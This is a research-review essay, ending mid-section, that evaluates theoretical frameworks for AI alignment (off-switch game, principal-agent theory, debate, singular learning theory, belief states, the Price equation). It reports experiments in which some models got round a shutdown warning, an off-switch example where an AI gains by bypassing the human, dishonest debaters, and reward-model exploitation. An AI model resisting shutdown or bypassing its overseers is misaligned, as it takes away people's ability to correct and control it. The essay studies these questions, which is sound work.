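A machine that maximises a fixed goal has a reason to avoid being switched off because, as the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a machine would leave its off switch alone. The answer resembles a standard theorem of decision theory, that free information never makes a rational decision-maker worse off on average.

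The game has two players, a human and a robot. The robot wants whatever the human wants but is unsure what that is. It is considering an action worth U to the human. It can act at once, switch itself off for a payoff of 0, or propose the action and let the human decide.

Suppose the robot believes that U is +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise. Acting is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. A human who knows U and makes no mistakes will allow the good action and block the bad one, so leaving the switch alone and deferring to the human is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average, 4 more than acting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that with a perfectly rational human, deferring is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

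Now suppose the human makes the wrong decision at rate e. Deferring is then worth

0.6(1 − e) × 10 − 0.4e × 10 = 6 − 10e

which falls below 2 once e exceeds 40%. A more confident robot tolerates fewer mistakes:

| Robot's belief that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring | Error rate at which deferring stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 − 10e | 40% |
| 80% | 6 | 8 − 10e | 20% |
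| 95% | 9 | 9.5 − 10e | 5% |

In this example the robot defers only while the human is wrong less often than the robot's own best guess would be. This rule is sensible for a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the toddler switch it off. The rule is less reassuring if the robot's confidence is misplaced. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) likewise proves that when the human is imperfectly rational, the robot will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain.

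Designers cannot simply make a robot more uncertain, because a robot that is less certain than the evidence warrants defers more but is less useful. The loss of usefulness grows with the number of actions the robot can choose from.

The original game also assumes that the human knows everything relevant that the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) removes this assumption. In its example, an AI has code for deleting some files. Only the AI knows whether the code suits old or new computers, and only the human knows which kind it will run on. All four combinations are equally likely.

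| | Old-style code | New-style code |
|---|---|---|
| Old computer | +3 | −5 |
| New computer | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks, the human does best to refuse on an old computer and agree on a new one, for an average payoff of 1. If the AI instead runs old-style code without asking and asks only about new-style code, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4, or 1.75. So an AI that wants exactly what a perfectly rational human wants can still have a reason to bypass the human. Garber and colleagues also found cases where giving the human more information makes the AI defer less.

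The most doubtful assumption is that the AI shares the human's goal. Developers train language models on rewards, and nobody has shown that this produces a model that pursues its user's goal and treats a shutdown command as evidence about that goal. The game describes how such a model would behave but not how to build one.

Experiments on shutdown do not settle this. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes work in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a list of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next one would shut them down. Three models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) got round the shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. An instruction to allow shutdown cut this to 2% or less for the two OpenAI models but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the resistance in three leading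 models by telling them how to comply.

In the game's terms, the models may have been confident that the user wanted the problems solved, and clearer instructions may have corrected them. But a model that follows its most explicit instruction would behave the same way. To tell these explanations apart, an experimenter would have to vary how unsure the model is about the user's wishes, which these experiments did not do.

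Another theorem makes shutdown look harder. The philosopher Elliott Thornley proved in 2024 that, under six assumptions, an agent will try to stop anyone pressing its shutdown button if it prefers what it expects to happen when the button stays unpressed. One assumption is that the agent cares about the results of interfering with the button but not about the interference itself. Thorstad compares this with a dog that would rather eat something disgusting than not, but drops it when told to, because a preference can depend on whether somebody has made a request. Thorstad also argues that an agent with several goals may have some, such as respect for people's wishes, that count against self-preservation.

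### Principals, agents and incomplete contracts

Economists have long studied how one party, the principal, can get another, the agent, to act in the principal's interest. Suppose a project succeeds 80% of the time if the agent works hard and 40% of the time if not, and hard work costs the agent 1. The principal can see only whether the project succeeded, and can pay a bonus w for success but cannot fine the agent for failure. The agent will work hard if

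0.8w − 1 ≥ 0.4w

so the bonus must be at least 2.5. The agent then earns 0.8 × 2.5 = 2 on average for work that costs 1. The extra 1 is an "agency rent", which the principal pays because it cannot watch the agent.

Principal-agent theory seems to map naturally onto AI. The developer or user is the principal, the model is the agent, the reward is the bonus, and the hidden effort is anything the overseer cannot check. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) extends the mapping to AI agents that give one another tasks, and argues that economists already have terms for much of what safety researchers call scheming, an AI's secret pursuit of a goal.

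In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield borrow the related idea that no employment contract can cover every situation. Likewise, no reward can specify the right behaviour in every situation. People fill the gaps in contracts with law, custom and common sense, which a machine following its reward may ignore. The conflict here comes from what the principal left unspecified, so it can arise even if the agent starts with no interests of its own.

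The alignment researcher Paul Christiano has described a future in which AI systems that seek influence learn to game whatever standards people apply, until people can no longer recover control. The economist Robin Hanson replied in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* that this fear does not fit the large literature on agency failures. He sees no reason in that literature to expect that more capable agents would leave their principals catastrophically worse off.

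*And the AI would have got away with it too, if* replies that Hanson's argument depends on institutions that can detect and punish abuse, which powerful AI might evade. Another reader searched the five review articles Hanson had cited and found no models in which the agent is fully rational and the principal is not.

Carlier and Davidson (2020), in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, then examined the literature more thoroughly. They found that economists rarely consider agents more intelligent than their principals, and that small changes in the models' assumptions change the results. In the bonus example, if the principal can charge the agent an entry fee of 1, the agent still works hard and the rent falls to zero. They also considered agency rents too narrow a measure, because rents cover only part of what people fear from AI. Their conclusion gives little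 support to either side, since findings about employees and managers do not carry over easily to advanced AI. But Carlier and Davidson thought new models could still help, for example by estimating how much wealth AI agents might accumulate through rents.

A more basic doubt is that an employer designing a bonus scheme must work with the preferences an employee already has, while an AI developer can change the agent's preferences. Buchanan and Foster further trained a small model, Llama 3.1, towards two chosen attitudes to risk, and its later portfolio choices closely matched both, although such choices are a narrow test.

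It is also unclear whether promises motivate models at all. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, ranked outcomes, such as saving lives in particular countries, by how much each of seven models preferred them. The rankings predicted 94% of further choices. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a supposed competition whose sponsor would fund a given outcome if the model won. Other models judged the work without knowing what the sponsor had promised.

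| What differed between the two prompts | How often judges preferred the first version |
|---|---|
| Outcome the model ranks high, against one it ranks low | 51.2% |
| Direct appeal to try hard, against no appeal | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer, against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome, against no outcome | 40.5% |

The models could evidently do better or worse work, but promising them an outcome they preferred did not reliably change its quality. This result fits poorly with a theory in which agents work for what they value. The experiment does not show what rewards do during training, since those rewards change the model itself.

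### Debate between AIs

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, suggested that a person could supervise AI systems that know more than they do by judging a debate between two of them arguing for opposite answers. They based this on interactive proofs, in which a weak computer checks claims made by a powerful but untrusted one. In 1990 Adi Shamir completed a proof that such a checker can verify the answer to any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size. Solving these problems may still take an astronomical amount of time.

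Debate achieves the same with a simpler method. Suppose the question is whether the first player can force a win in a game that lasts 20 moves, with two options at each move and no draws. There are 2²⁰, or about a million, ways to play. Debater A says yes and plays first, while debater B says no and plays second. The judge looks only at who won. With perfect play, A wins if the first player can force a win and B wins otherwise, so the judge gets the right answer by checking one game out of about a million.

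Irving, Christiano and Amodei showed that a judge who can do only a polynomial amount of work can settle any PSPACE question by judging a debate between two advisers. With a single adviser who can only hand over a written argument, the same judge can settle questions in NP, a class that most computer scientists believe is much smaller.

In the mapping, the debaters are trained models and the judge is a person or a weaker model. The most doubtful assumption is perfect play. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) describes how a dishonest debater can exploit an opponent who falls short of it. Suppose the dishonest debater, A, wants to persuade the judge that a huge composite number is prime. A divides the possible factors into 100 ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. At least one of these claims is false, but finding a false one may require factoring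 the number, and no published method does that quickly for very large numbers on ordinary computers. The opponent, B, can run a fast test that shows the number is not prime and still be unable to say which claim is wrong. If B has to pick one claim to challenge, it will usually pick a true one and lose.

In the 2025 protocol, A still breaks the problem into smaller claims, but B no longer has to find the error. Instead, B estimates the probability that each claim is true, and A has to show that an estimate is inaccurate. If A can't tell which claim is false either, it has no good way to choose which estimate to challenge. The honest debater can then win using about as much computation as its opponent.

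This guarantee requires a new assumption, that the final answer does not depend on tiny changes in the estimates. The prime number example violates it, because the chance that all 100 claims are true is only 37% if each independently has a 99% chance of being true, but 99% if each has a 99.99% chance. Whether the important arguments in AI supervision are stable in this sense is an empirical question that cannot be settled by the theorem.

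Experiments have tested whether debate helps judges, mostly using reading-comprehension questions about a text that only the debaters can see. In 2022 Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that very short debates did not help people. Longer debates did better. Julian Michael and colleagues reported in 2023 that people judging debates between human experts were right 84% of the time, compared with 74% when they questioned a single expert who might be arguing for the wrong answer. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues used language models as debaters and found that human judges were right 88% of the time and weaker models 76%, compared with 60% and 48% without help. A larger study that year by Zachary Kenton and colleagues, with models as judges, found that debate usually beat a single adviser. But when the judge lacked skill rather than information, debate had no consistent advantage over letting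 the judge answer alone.

That last result matters most for the import because the theorem concerns a judge who has all the facts but too little computing power, while the clearest successes come from judges who could not see the text. Quoting a hidden passage is easier for a debater than explaining a long proof.

### The four imports and the criteria

| Import | Measurable | Assumptions | Reinterpreted | Could have proved false | Knew both fields |
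|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | Yes, through choices | Tested, partly false | Little | The axioms yes, "maximises something" no | Some |
| Off-switch game | Payoffs only in the model; uncertainty not yet | Relaxed on paper, unchecked in trained models | Yes | Rarely so far | Yes |
| Principal-agent theory | Partly | Doubtful | In part | Rarely so far | Some |
| Debate | Yes, through judges' accuracy | One false and replaced, the new one unchecked | Yes | Yes | Yes |

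Of these imports, debate does best. Its supporters found the assumption that fails and replaced it. Experiments were also able to show that debate doesn't help judges, and the first ones did. Debate's weakness is that those experiments don't closely match the theorem's conditions.

Researchers can measure how consistent a model's choices are, so expected utility theory is useful for auditing models, even if it is not useful for predicting that capable systems will become dangerous maximisers.

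The other two imports need more work. The off-switch game has a precise mapping, but there is no established way to measure its central quantity, the machine's uncertainty about what people want, in a language model. Principal-agent theory has many results, but they usually concern an agent that has fixed preferences and responds to payment, and language models may not meet either condition.

These grades bear on a wider dispute about "agent foundations", the part of alignment theory that studies idealised agents mathematically. Some alignment researchers complain that its theorists leave assumptions implicit, build abstractions on abstractions, and state vague ideas with unjustified precision. Others add that the field has done little to check its mathematics against language models, even though these have been widely available since 2022.

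Defenders reply that nobody can experiment on a superintelligent system before one exists, so theory has to go beyond today's models. They also point to research programmes that do state their assumptions, and note that the critics ask for more rigour while complaining about too much formalism. The first reply is fair, but current models still provide evidence about the kind of system developers are likely to build next.

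The critics are right about expected utility if *There are no coherence theorems* is correct that authors overlooked the problem with completeness for more than a decade. The off-switch game is a counterexample because Hadfield-Menell and colleagues wrote down their assumptions, which allowed others to drop them one at a time. Besides Garber and colleagues' work on private information, *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) allowed for other kinds of human irrationality, and later papers allowed for differing goals and costly human feedback.

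## Alignment imports measured inside trained networks

Economic theories describe an agent from outside, by its choices and payoffs. Two other imports, singular learning theory and computational mechanics, describe the inside of a neural network. Researchers can estimate their main quantities from the network's weights and activations (the values its neurons compute for a given input). Singular learning theory comes from algebraic geometry and Bayesian statistics, and computational mechanics comes from the physics of complex systems.

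### Why networks break classical statistics

Much of classical statistics assumes that a model has one best setting of its parameters and that the loss rises in every direction around it. Statisticians call such a model regular. Neural networks are not regular. Consider a network that multiplies its input by one weight, w₁, and then by another, w₂. The settings (2, 3), (1, 6) and (12, ½) all multiply the input by 6, so if 6 is the best multiplier, they lie on a curve of equally good settings. Large networks have this kind of freedom in many places. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) gives the example of a weight matrix with a column of zeros, where the corresponding row of the preceding matrix can take any values without affecting the loss.

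The mathematician Sumio Watanabe has spent over two decades developing a theory for such "singular" models. It concerns Bayesian learning, which does not pick a single setting. The learner starts with a prior, which gives every setting a probability, and then shifts probability towards the settings that predict the data well. The free energy of a model, named after the quantity in physics, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the whole dataset, averaged over the prior. A Bayesian who compares models prefers the one with the lowest free energy. Watanabe proved that for n examples, and leaving out terms that stay bounded as n grows,

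F ≈ nL + λ ln n − (m − 1) ln ln n

where L is the loss per example at the best settings, λ is the learning coefficient, and m is a whole number called the multiplicity. In a regular model with d parameters, λ is d/2 and m is 1, which gives the penalty for extra parameters that statisticians have long used. In a singular model λ is often much smaller.

The learning coefficient measures how fast good settings run out as the standard rises. The share of settings whose loss is within ε of the best shrinks as

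V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (ln 1/ε)^(m−1)

for some constant c.

### Two weights, worked through

If the correct output of the two-weight network is always zero, its average squared error is K = w₁²w₂² (for inputs whose squares average 1). The error vanishes when either weight is zero, so the best settings form a cross. A regular model with two weights could have the loss w₁² + w₂², which vanishes at a single point. With both weights between −1 and 1, the share of settings whose loss is below ε is:

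| ε | Loss w₁² + w₂² | Loss w₁²w₂² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.79% | 33% |
| 0.0001 | 0.0079% | 5.6% |
| 0.000001 | 0.000079% | 0.79% |

In the regular model, a tolerance 100 times smaller leaves a share 100 times smaller, so λ is 1, half the number of weights.

For the singular model, write δ for √ε and look at positive weights, since the other three quarters of the square are the same. If w₁ is below δ, any w₂ will do. If w₁ is larger, w₂ must stay below δ/w₁. Adding these up gives a share of δ + δ ln(1/δ), or

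√ε (1 + ½ ln 1/ε)

The power of ε is 1/2, so λ is 1/2, and the single logarithm makes m equal to 2.

With 10,000 examples, the regular model's penalty is ln n, or 9.2, and the singular model's is 4.6 minus ln 9.2, or about 2.4. If both fit the data equally well, the difference favours the singular model by a factor of about 900, whereas counting parameters would rate the two equally. Integrating directly over the square, without sampling noise, gives a factor of about 630, because the formula omits the bounded terms.

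### Estimating the coefficient by sampling

Nobody can calculate λ by hand for a large network. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, defined a local version, which describes only the surroundings of the weights w* that training actually reached, and found a way to estimate it:

1. Start at w* and continue with small training steps, adding random noise to each.
2. Pull the weights gently back towards w*, so that they stay nearby.
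3. Average the loss along the way and compare it with the loss at w*.

The estimate is

λ̂ = (n / ln n) × [average L(w) − L(w*)]

With 10,000 examples and an average rise in loss of 0.05, the estimate is 54, the value for a regular model with 108 weights. If many nearby settings of a network's weights work about equally well, the noise raises the loss only a little, so the coefficient is low.

Lau and colleagues report accurate estimates of the coefficient for networks with up to 100 million weights whose layers only multiply and add, where the true value is known. When they trained an image classifier, larger training steps and smaller batches of examples each lowered the coefficient and raised accuracy on new images, even though the training loss usually fell to almost zero regardless of the settings.

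### How training data could favour the wrong solution

*You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) argues that alignment depends on understanding how data shapes a network's internal structure. Most current alignment methods change what a model trains on, such as example conversations or people's ratings. The data influences which internal algorithm forms, and the algorithm determines what the model does on inputs unlike any in training. Developers control only the data, and they mostly test the resulting behavior rather than the algorithm.

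Watanabe's formula suggests how this could go wrong. Imagine two solutions to the same training data, an intended one and a simpler shortcut. The intended solution has a loss lower by a per example but a learning coefficient higher by b. A Bayesian learner then prefers the shortcut as long as

n / ln n < b/a

If a is 0.001 and b is 10, the shortcut wins until there are about 117,000 examples. So training can produce the wrong model even when the intended behaviour fits the data best. If both solutions fit the training data equally well, a is zero and the shortcut wins however much data there is.

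But developers train networks by gradient descent, which follows the loss downhill to a single setting, and Levine calls it a central open question whether gradient descent tends toward the same solutions as a Bayesian learner. Some evidence suggests it can. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues describe an experiment by Liam Carroll and colleagues in which small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, learned to fit a straight-line relationship to examples in their input. Training first approached a general solution with a low coefficient and later moved to a memorised one with a higher coefficient, as a Bayesian learner would when given more data. The simpler, general solution was the better one here, so a low coefficient does not by itself indicate good or bad behaviour.

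Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, tested the case in which two solutions fit the training data equally well. They trained small transformers to judge whether a string of brackets is correctly nested. The training data left out strings such as "))((", which has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but is not nested. A network could therefore get every training example right by checking the nesting or just by counting brackets. On average, 100 networks correctly rejected 31% of the omitted strings, and most had learned to count.

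Wang and Murfet then estimated how each training string affects the learning coefficient of each solution, and used the results to design new strings. The strings in the first set were correctly nested except for extra closing brackets at the end. They raised the nesting solution's coefficient and barely changed the counting solution's. All 100 networks trained with them learned to count, and average accuracy on the left-out strings fell to 0.4%. The second set was meant to raise the counting solution's coefficient, but it lowered both coefficients, with a larger drop for the nesting solution, and accuracy rose to 50%. Both rules give the same answer on every added string, so the strings provided no evidence about which rule was intended.

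This is a success for the theory, since the measurements came before the retraining and the outcome could have been the opposite. The second set is only a partial success, because the networks changed in the intended direction but the coefficients did not. Wang and Murfet suspect that their changes to the data were too large for a calculation that assumes very small ones.

They also studied a language model with 3 million weights. Such models usually develop a circuit (a group of components that work together) that continues repeated text. For example, once "the cat" has appeared, a later "the" makes "cat" more likely. Ignoring the words that most strongly engage this circuit during training almost entirely stopped it from forming. Counting those words four times made it form sooner, often with three of its key components instead of the one or two that ordinary training produced.

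### Models with billions of weights

Nobody knows the true coefficient for large transformers, so researchers need other ways to check the estimates. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) used compression in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*. If a network's weights can vary a lot without hurting performance, rounding them should do little harm. They tested open language models from the Pythia family with up to 6.9 billion weights and found that those with higher estimated coefficients tolerated less compression. For rounding, the relationship was close to linear over much of training.

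In September 2026 Wang, Donoway and Murfet, in *Patterning in Practice*, applied the bracket method to a practical problem. Reward models, which score answers during reinforcement learning, tend to prefer long and heavily formatted answers, and the language models trained on those scores learn to exploit the preference. Wang and colleagues worked with a reward model of 9 billion weights, built on Google's Gemma 2, that had learned from 74,508 pairs of answers, one marked as better than the other. For each pair they estimated a "susceptibility", which is how much some property φ of the model would change if the pair counted for more:

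χ = −Cov(φ, ℓ − L)

Here ℓ is the loss on that pair, L is the average loss on all pairs, and the covariance is taken over network weights sampled near the trained ones. If the sampled networks that do well on a pair also do well on a benchmark, giving that pair more weight in training should improve the benchmark score. Wang and colleagues used the loss on several groups of benchmark questions as the properties, solved for the pair weights that would shift these losses as they wanted, and retrained the model.

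Accuracy rose from 42.4% to 56.6% on questions where the worse answer was longer or more formatted, and fell from 87.6% to 73.6% where the better answer was. Overall accuracy hardly changed. As a side effect, accuracy dropped from 96% to 52% on the easy cases of questions about whether a model should answer a harmless request. Wang and colleagues traced much of this drop to 2,112 pairs in which the rejected answer was a short refusal and the chosen one was at least twice as long. Restoring those pairs to their normal weight reversed about two thirds of the drop.

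The same weights worked almost as well on a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, although nobody measured susceptibilities in that model. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, they gained only 2.8 points. The susceptibility measurements took about 2,000 hours on Nvidia B200 chips. A competing method, which suppresses formatting-related activity inside a reward model without retraining, has gained up to 13.2 points on another model.

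### Vaintrob's objection

The mathematician Dmitry Vaintrob accepts Watanabe's theorem and admires many of these experiments, but he doubts that the theorem explains their results. He thinks researchers are measuring how a network's loss responds to noise and to changes in the data, much as physicists measure a material's heat capacity and susceptibility. Neither quantity requires a singularity. The theorem holds for a fixed number of weights as the amount of data grows without limit. Real networks have many weights, and in the worst case, the amount of data needed for the theorem's predictions to become accurate might grow exponentially with the number of weights.

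If the correct multiplier in the two-weight network is 0.01 instead of 0, the best settings form a smooth curve and not a cross, so m is 1. But it takes roughly 1/0.01², or 10,000, examples to tell 0.01 from 0, and with far fewer the network behaves as if the cross were real. A large weight matrix combines many such multipliers, whose sizes often fall off gradually. At any realistic n, some of them are therefore just becoming distinguishable from 0, so no single λ describes the network over a wide range of n. Vaintrob argues that for such matrices the singular formula gets even the approximate growth of the free energy wrong.

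A second example is networks that learn modular addition, which is adding numbers as on a clock face. A theory confirmed by experiment gives these networks a free energy whose main term comes from the random spread of weights across many neurons. That term is not a rational number, so it cannot be a learning coefficient, which must be rational.

The formula for susceptibilities supports Vaintrob's interpretation. Wang and colleagues present the formula as a standard result of Bayesian statistics, and it holds whether or not the model is singular. Singular learning theory contributes a proof that the sampling estimate converges to the right value as data grows.

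Ji, Wang and Sun give more direct evidence in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (November 2026). They examined all 144 components of a Pythia model with a billion weights at 154 points in training. The usual sampler moved each weight by several times its own size and changed the model's predictions, so its samples no longer described the region around the trained network. Pulling the samples toward the trained weights strongly enough to prevent this left an estimate that reflected only the prior. When Ji and colleagues restricted the samples to settings that preserve the predictions, the loss was almost exactly the quadratic bowl assumed in classical statistics, and departures from that shape changed the estimate by about 0.03%. The estimate also kept growing as they lowered the sampling temperature, although under the theory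 it should level off at λ. The bowl's curvatures ranged from small to large without a gap, much as Vaintrob's argument would suggest.

Ji and colleagues also compared this geometry with a 26-component circuit that matches brackets, which they had identified separately by removing or altering components. As the loss around a component became steeper, removing that component usually did more harm, with a typical correlation of 0.51. But the correlation was almost the same (0.50) when they paired each component's steepness with the average effect of removing any component, so much of the match comes from a trend shared by the whole model. At the end of training, the ranking of components by estimated coefficient correlated with their ranking by importance on artificial bracket strings (0.64), but hardly at all with their ranking by importance on brackets in natural text (0.16).

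Defenders of the singular theory can answer that its estimates are accurate in the linear networks where the true coefficient is known, and that the bracket experiment relied on the theory's own rule that the solution with the lower coefficient wins. These replies show that the theory can work in small or simple networks, but the evidence from larger ones so far supports Vaintrob.

The measurements are useful either way, but the dispute matters because only a theorem could support conclusions about untested cases. Without one, the estimated coefficient is an empirical indicator that can be trusted only on the kinds of model where somebody has checked it.

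### A comparison with catastrophe theory

Researchers who track the learning coefficient during training see it jump at certain moments, and they interpret the jumps as new structure forming inside the network. Users of catastrophe theory were also interested in sudden change, and they too applied a deep theorem about singularities to systems far from pure mathematics.

The two theories differ, however, in the function they study. Zeeman could not write down the function V that was supposed to govern an angry dog's behavior, whereas AI developers choose the loss and can compute it for any setting of the weights.

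Singular learning theory also retains its numerical values. Thom's classification gave none because it ignores smooth changes of coordinates, but Lau and colleagues prove that the learning coefficient stays the same under such changes. The coefficient is therefore a definite number that an experiment can contradict, and Ji and colleagues may have found a case where it fails.

The improved reward model, like Zeeman's nesting fish, is weak evidence for the theorem behind it, because the covariance formula would hold even without singularities.

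### Belief states

Computational mechanics studies what an observer must remember about the past to predict the future as well as possible. The physicists James Crutchfield and Karl Young introduced its main ideas in 1989. If a source repeats 001 forever, someone who has just seen a 1 and someone who has just seen 10 both expect a 0 next, but they expect different symbols after that. A good predictor must therefore distinguish the two situations, even though its next guess is the same in both.

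Often the observer cannot be sure what situation the source is in. Let a source have two hidden states, A and B. In state A it produces a 0 with probability 0.9, and in state B with probability 0.1. After each symbol it switches state with probability 0.1. An observer who starts with no idea and sees a 0 should think that the source was in A with probability 0.9. Allowing for a switch, the probability that it is in A now is

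0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

The same calculation lowers this probability to 0.37 if the next symbol is a 1 and raises it to 0.88 if the symbol is another 0. These probabilities are the observer's belief state. With two hidden states, a belief is a point on a line, and with three, it is a point in a triangle. The beliefs that result from all possible sequences can form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales.

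A language model is trained only to predict the next token (a word or part of one) and is never shown the hidden states. But if it predicts well, it should hold something equivalent to these beliefs. In 2024 Adam Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer on sequences from a source with known hidden states. They calculated the correct belief at each point and looked for a fixed linear formula that converts the transformer's activations into that belief. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) recounts that the activations contained an image of the predicted pattern, including its fractal structure. The test was demanding because the mathematics determined the pattern's shape before anyone looked inside the network.

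Later work moved to larger models and more natural text, with weaker results. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) gave existing language models sequences from such sources in their prompts. The belief states were readable from the activations, and changing them changed the models' predictions. However, next-token probabilities are a linear function of the belief state, so the effect could come from those probabilities alone.

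*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) trained a model on readable text controlled by a hidden variable with eight values. The best layer's activations accounted for about half of the variation in the correct beliefs. These activations identified the variable's current value 58% of the time, compared with 76% for an ideal observer and 12.5% for guessing.

Nobody knows the hidden states behind ordinary text, so researchers must search for belief-like shapes without knowing what they should look like. Levinson (2026) found 13 candidate groups of features in a Gemma 2 model with 9 billion weights, as reported in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*. Levinson calls the evidence preliminary because similar shapes can arise without carrying information about beliefs.

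The theory also has a gap that matters particularly for alignment. *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) points out that, because the theory describes an ideal predictor of the training source, it does not predict how a network will treat kinds of sequence absent from its training data. Both bracket rules, for example, predict the training data perfectly.

### Both imports against the criteria

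| Import | Measurable | Assumptions | Reinterpreted | Could have proved false | Knew both fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singular learning theory | Estimates only, except in simple networks | Hold in some small cases, doubtful in large ones | Yes, as a property of one trained network | Yes | Yes |
| Computational mechanics | Yes, if the source is known | Hold roughly in artificial tests, unknown for ordinary text | Little needed | Yes | Yes |

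Computational mechanics and singular learning theory both do better on these criteria than the off-switch game or principal-agent theory, mainly because experimental results can contradict them. Computational mechanics has the cleaner record, but researchers have mostly applied it to data sources they built themselves. Singular learning theory is meant to explain more. Researchers have tested its doubtful assumptions, though the latest result counted against it.

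The reward model is the clearest case so far of such a measurement changing a behaviour that matters for alignment. Its preference for long answers is a minor fault, but it meant the model was rewarding something other than what its developers wanted. Wang and colleagues could correct this preference because a benchmark had already revealed it. They used the same benchmark to design the correction and measure its success, and consulted their second benchmark when choosing the settings. The method therefore helps with known faults, but the hardest part of alignment concerns faults that no test has revealed.

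None of these studies used a learning coefficient or a belief state to forecast a harmful behaviour before a test found it. The bracket experiment suggests how researchers could try. They could train several language models that pass the same safety tests, measure them, publish a forecast of which ones will take a shortcut on new inputs, and only then test the models on those inputs.

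## Evolutionary mathematics tested in reinforcement learning experiments

Evolutionary mathematics describes how a population changes, whereas singular learning theory and computational mechanics describe a network at one point in training. Alignment researchers use evolutionary mathematics to study which habits spread through a model's answers during reinforcement learning. They began with an informal comparison and added the equations later.

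### Evolution as a warning

Natural selection favoured ancestors who left the most descendants, yet few people make that their aim. People want food, sex, company and respect, which used to lead to descendants, and they still want sex when contraception prevents it from producing children. Evan Hubinger and colleagues drew the parallel with AI in *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019). Developers reward a model for certain results, but the model might learn to pursue something that merely accompanied those results in training, and keep pursuing it when it no longer accompanies them.

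The AI researcher Quintin Pope objects that evolution is the wrong process to compare with AI training. Selection shaped genes, which set up a brain with some inborn drives, and each person then learns nearly everything else within one lifetime. AI training adjusts a model's weights directly, so it is closer to a person's lifetime of learning. Our ancestors also had no concept of genetic fitness, so selection could hardly have given them a desire for it. Language models learn about human intentions, graders and rewards from text, so training could teach them to pursue any of these. Others add that humans, who number eight billion, have not obviously failed at reproduction.

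These objections make the analogy almost useless for predicting how likely the failure is or which unintended aims to expect, but they don't show that AI training is safe.

Animal breeding is closer to AI training, because somebody chooses what to select. In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding silver foxes for tameness alone. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer recount in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) that within a few generations the foxes also had spotted coats, floppy ears and curled tails. Later researchers found that some of these traits had already appeared on the fur farms that supplied the foxes. Soubki and colleagues call the spread of such an untargeted trait "hitchhiking" and describe it with an equation from evolutionary biology.

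### The Price equation

George Price, who with Maynard Smith developed the idea of an evolutionarily stable strategy, published the equation in 1970. Let z be a parent's trait, z′ the average trait of its offspring, and ω its number of offspring divided by the average for all parents, so that ω averages 1.

1. Each parent counts in the next generation according to its number of offspring, so the offspring's average trait is avg(ωz′).
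2. The change in the average is therefore avg(ωz′) − avg(z). Writing z′ as z + Δz splits this into avg(ωz) − avg(z) and avg(ωΔz).
3. Because ω averages 1, avg(ωz) − avg(z) is the covariance of ω and z, which is the average of their product minus the product of their averages.

The result is

Δz̄ = Cov(ω, z) + avg(ωΔz)

The covariance is the selection term, which is positive if parents with more of the trait have more offspring. The other term, transmission, covers differences between parents and their own offspring.

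Suppose a breeder has four vixens and lets the tamer ones have more cubs. We score ears from 0 (upright) to 10 (fully floppy) and ignore the fathers.

| Vixen | Cubs | ω | Ear score | Cubs' average ear score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 1 | |
| B | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| D | 4 | 2 | 5 | 4.5 |

The vixens' average ear score is 3. The selection term is (0 + 2 + 4 + 10)/4 − 3 = 1, and the transmission term is (0 + 0 − 1 − 1)/4 = −0.5. The terms add up to 0.5, so the average should rise from 3 to 3.5, which matches the average of the eight cubs.

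The breeder chose by tameness, but tameness appears nowhere in the calculation. The ears changed because floppier vixens happened to have more cubs.

### From foxes to answers

In the version for language models, each member of the population is a prompt paired with one possible answer, and ω is the answer's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. If a model gives each of four answers 25% of the time, and a step changes these probabilities to 0%, 25%, 25% and 50%, then ω is 0, 1, 1 and 2, as for the vixens. If the answers contain 1, 2, 4 and 5 flattering phrases, the step raises the average from 3 to 4. The transmission term is zero because a given answer contains the same phrases whichever version of the model writes it.

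Soubki and colleagues first simulated 512 prompts with 16 possible answers each. Each answer had a hidden quality that determined how often it earned a reward, and some answers carried a label that had no effect on the reward. The label spread when it was more common among good answers and declined when it was more common among bad ones.

They then trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small language model, on multiple-choice arithmetic, rewarding only correct answers. Except in one set of runs without hints, each prompt included a hint, such as "Another person suggested D." The hints were right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the run.

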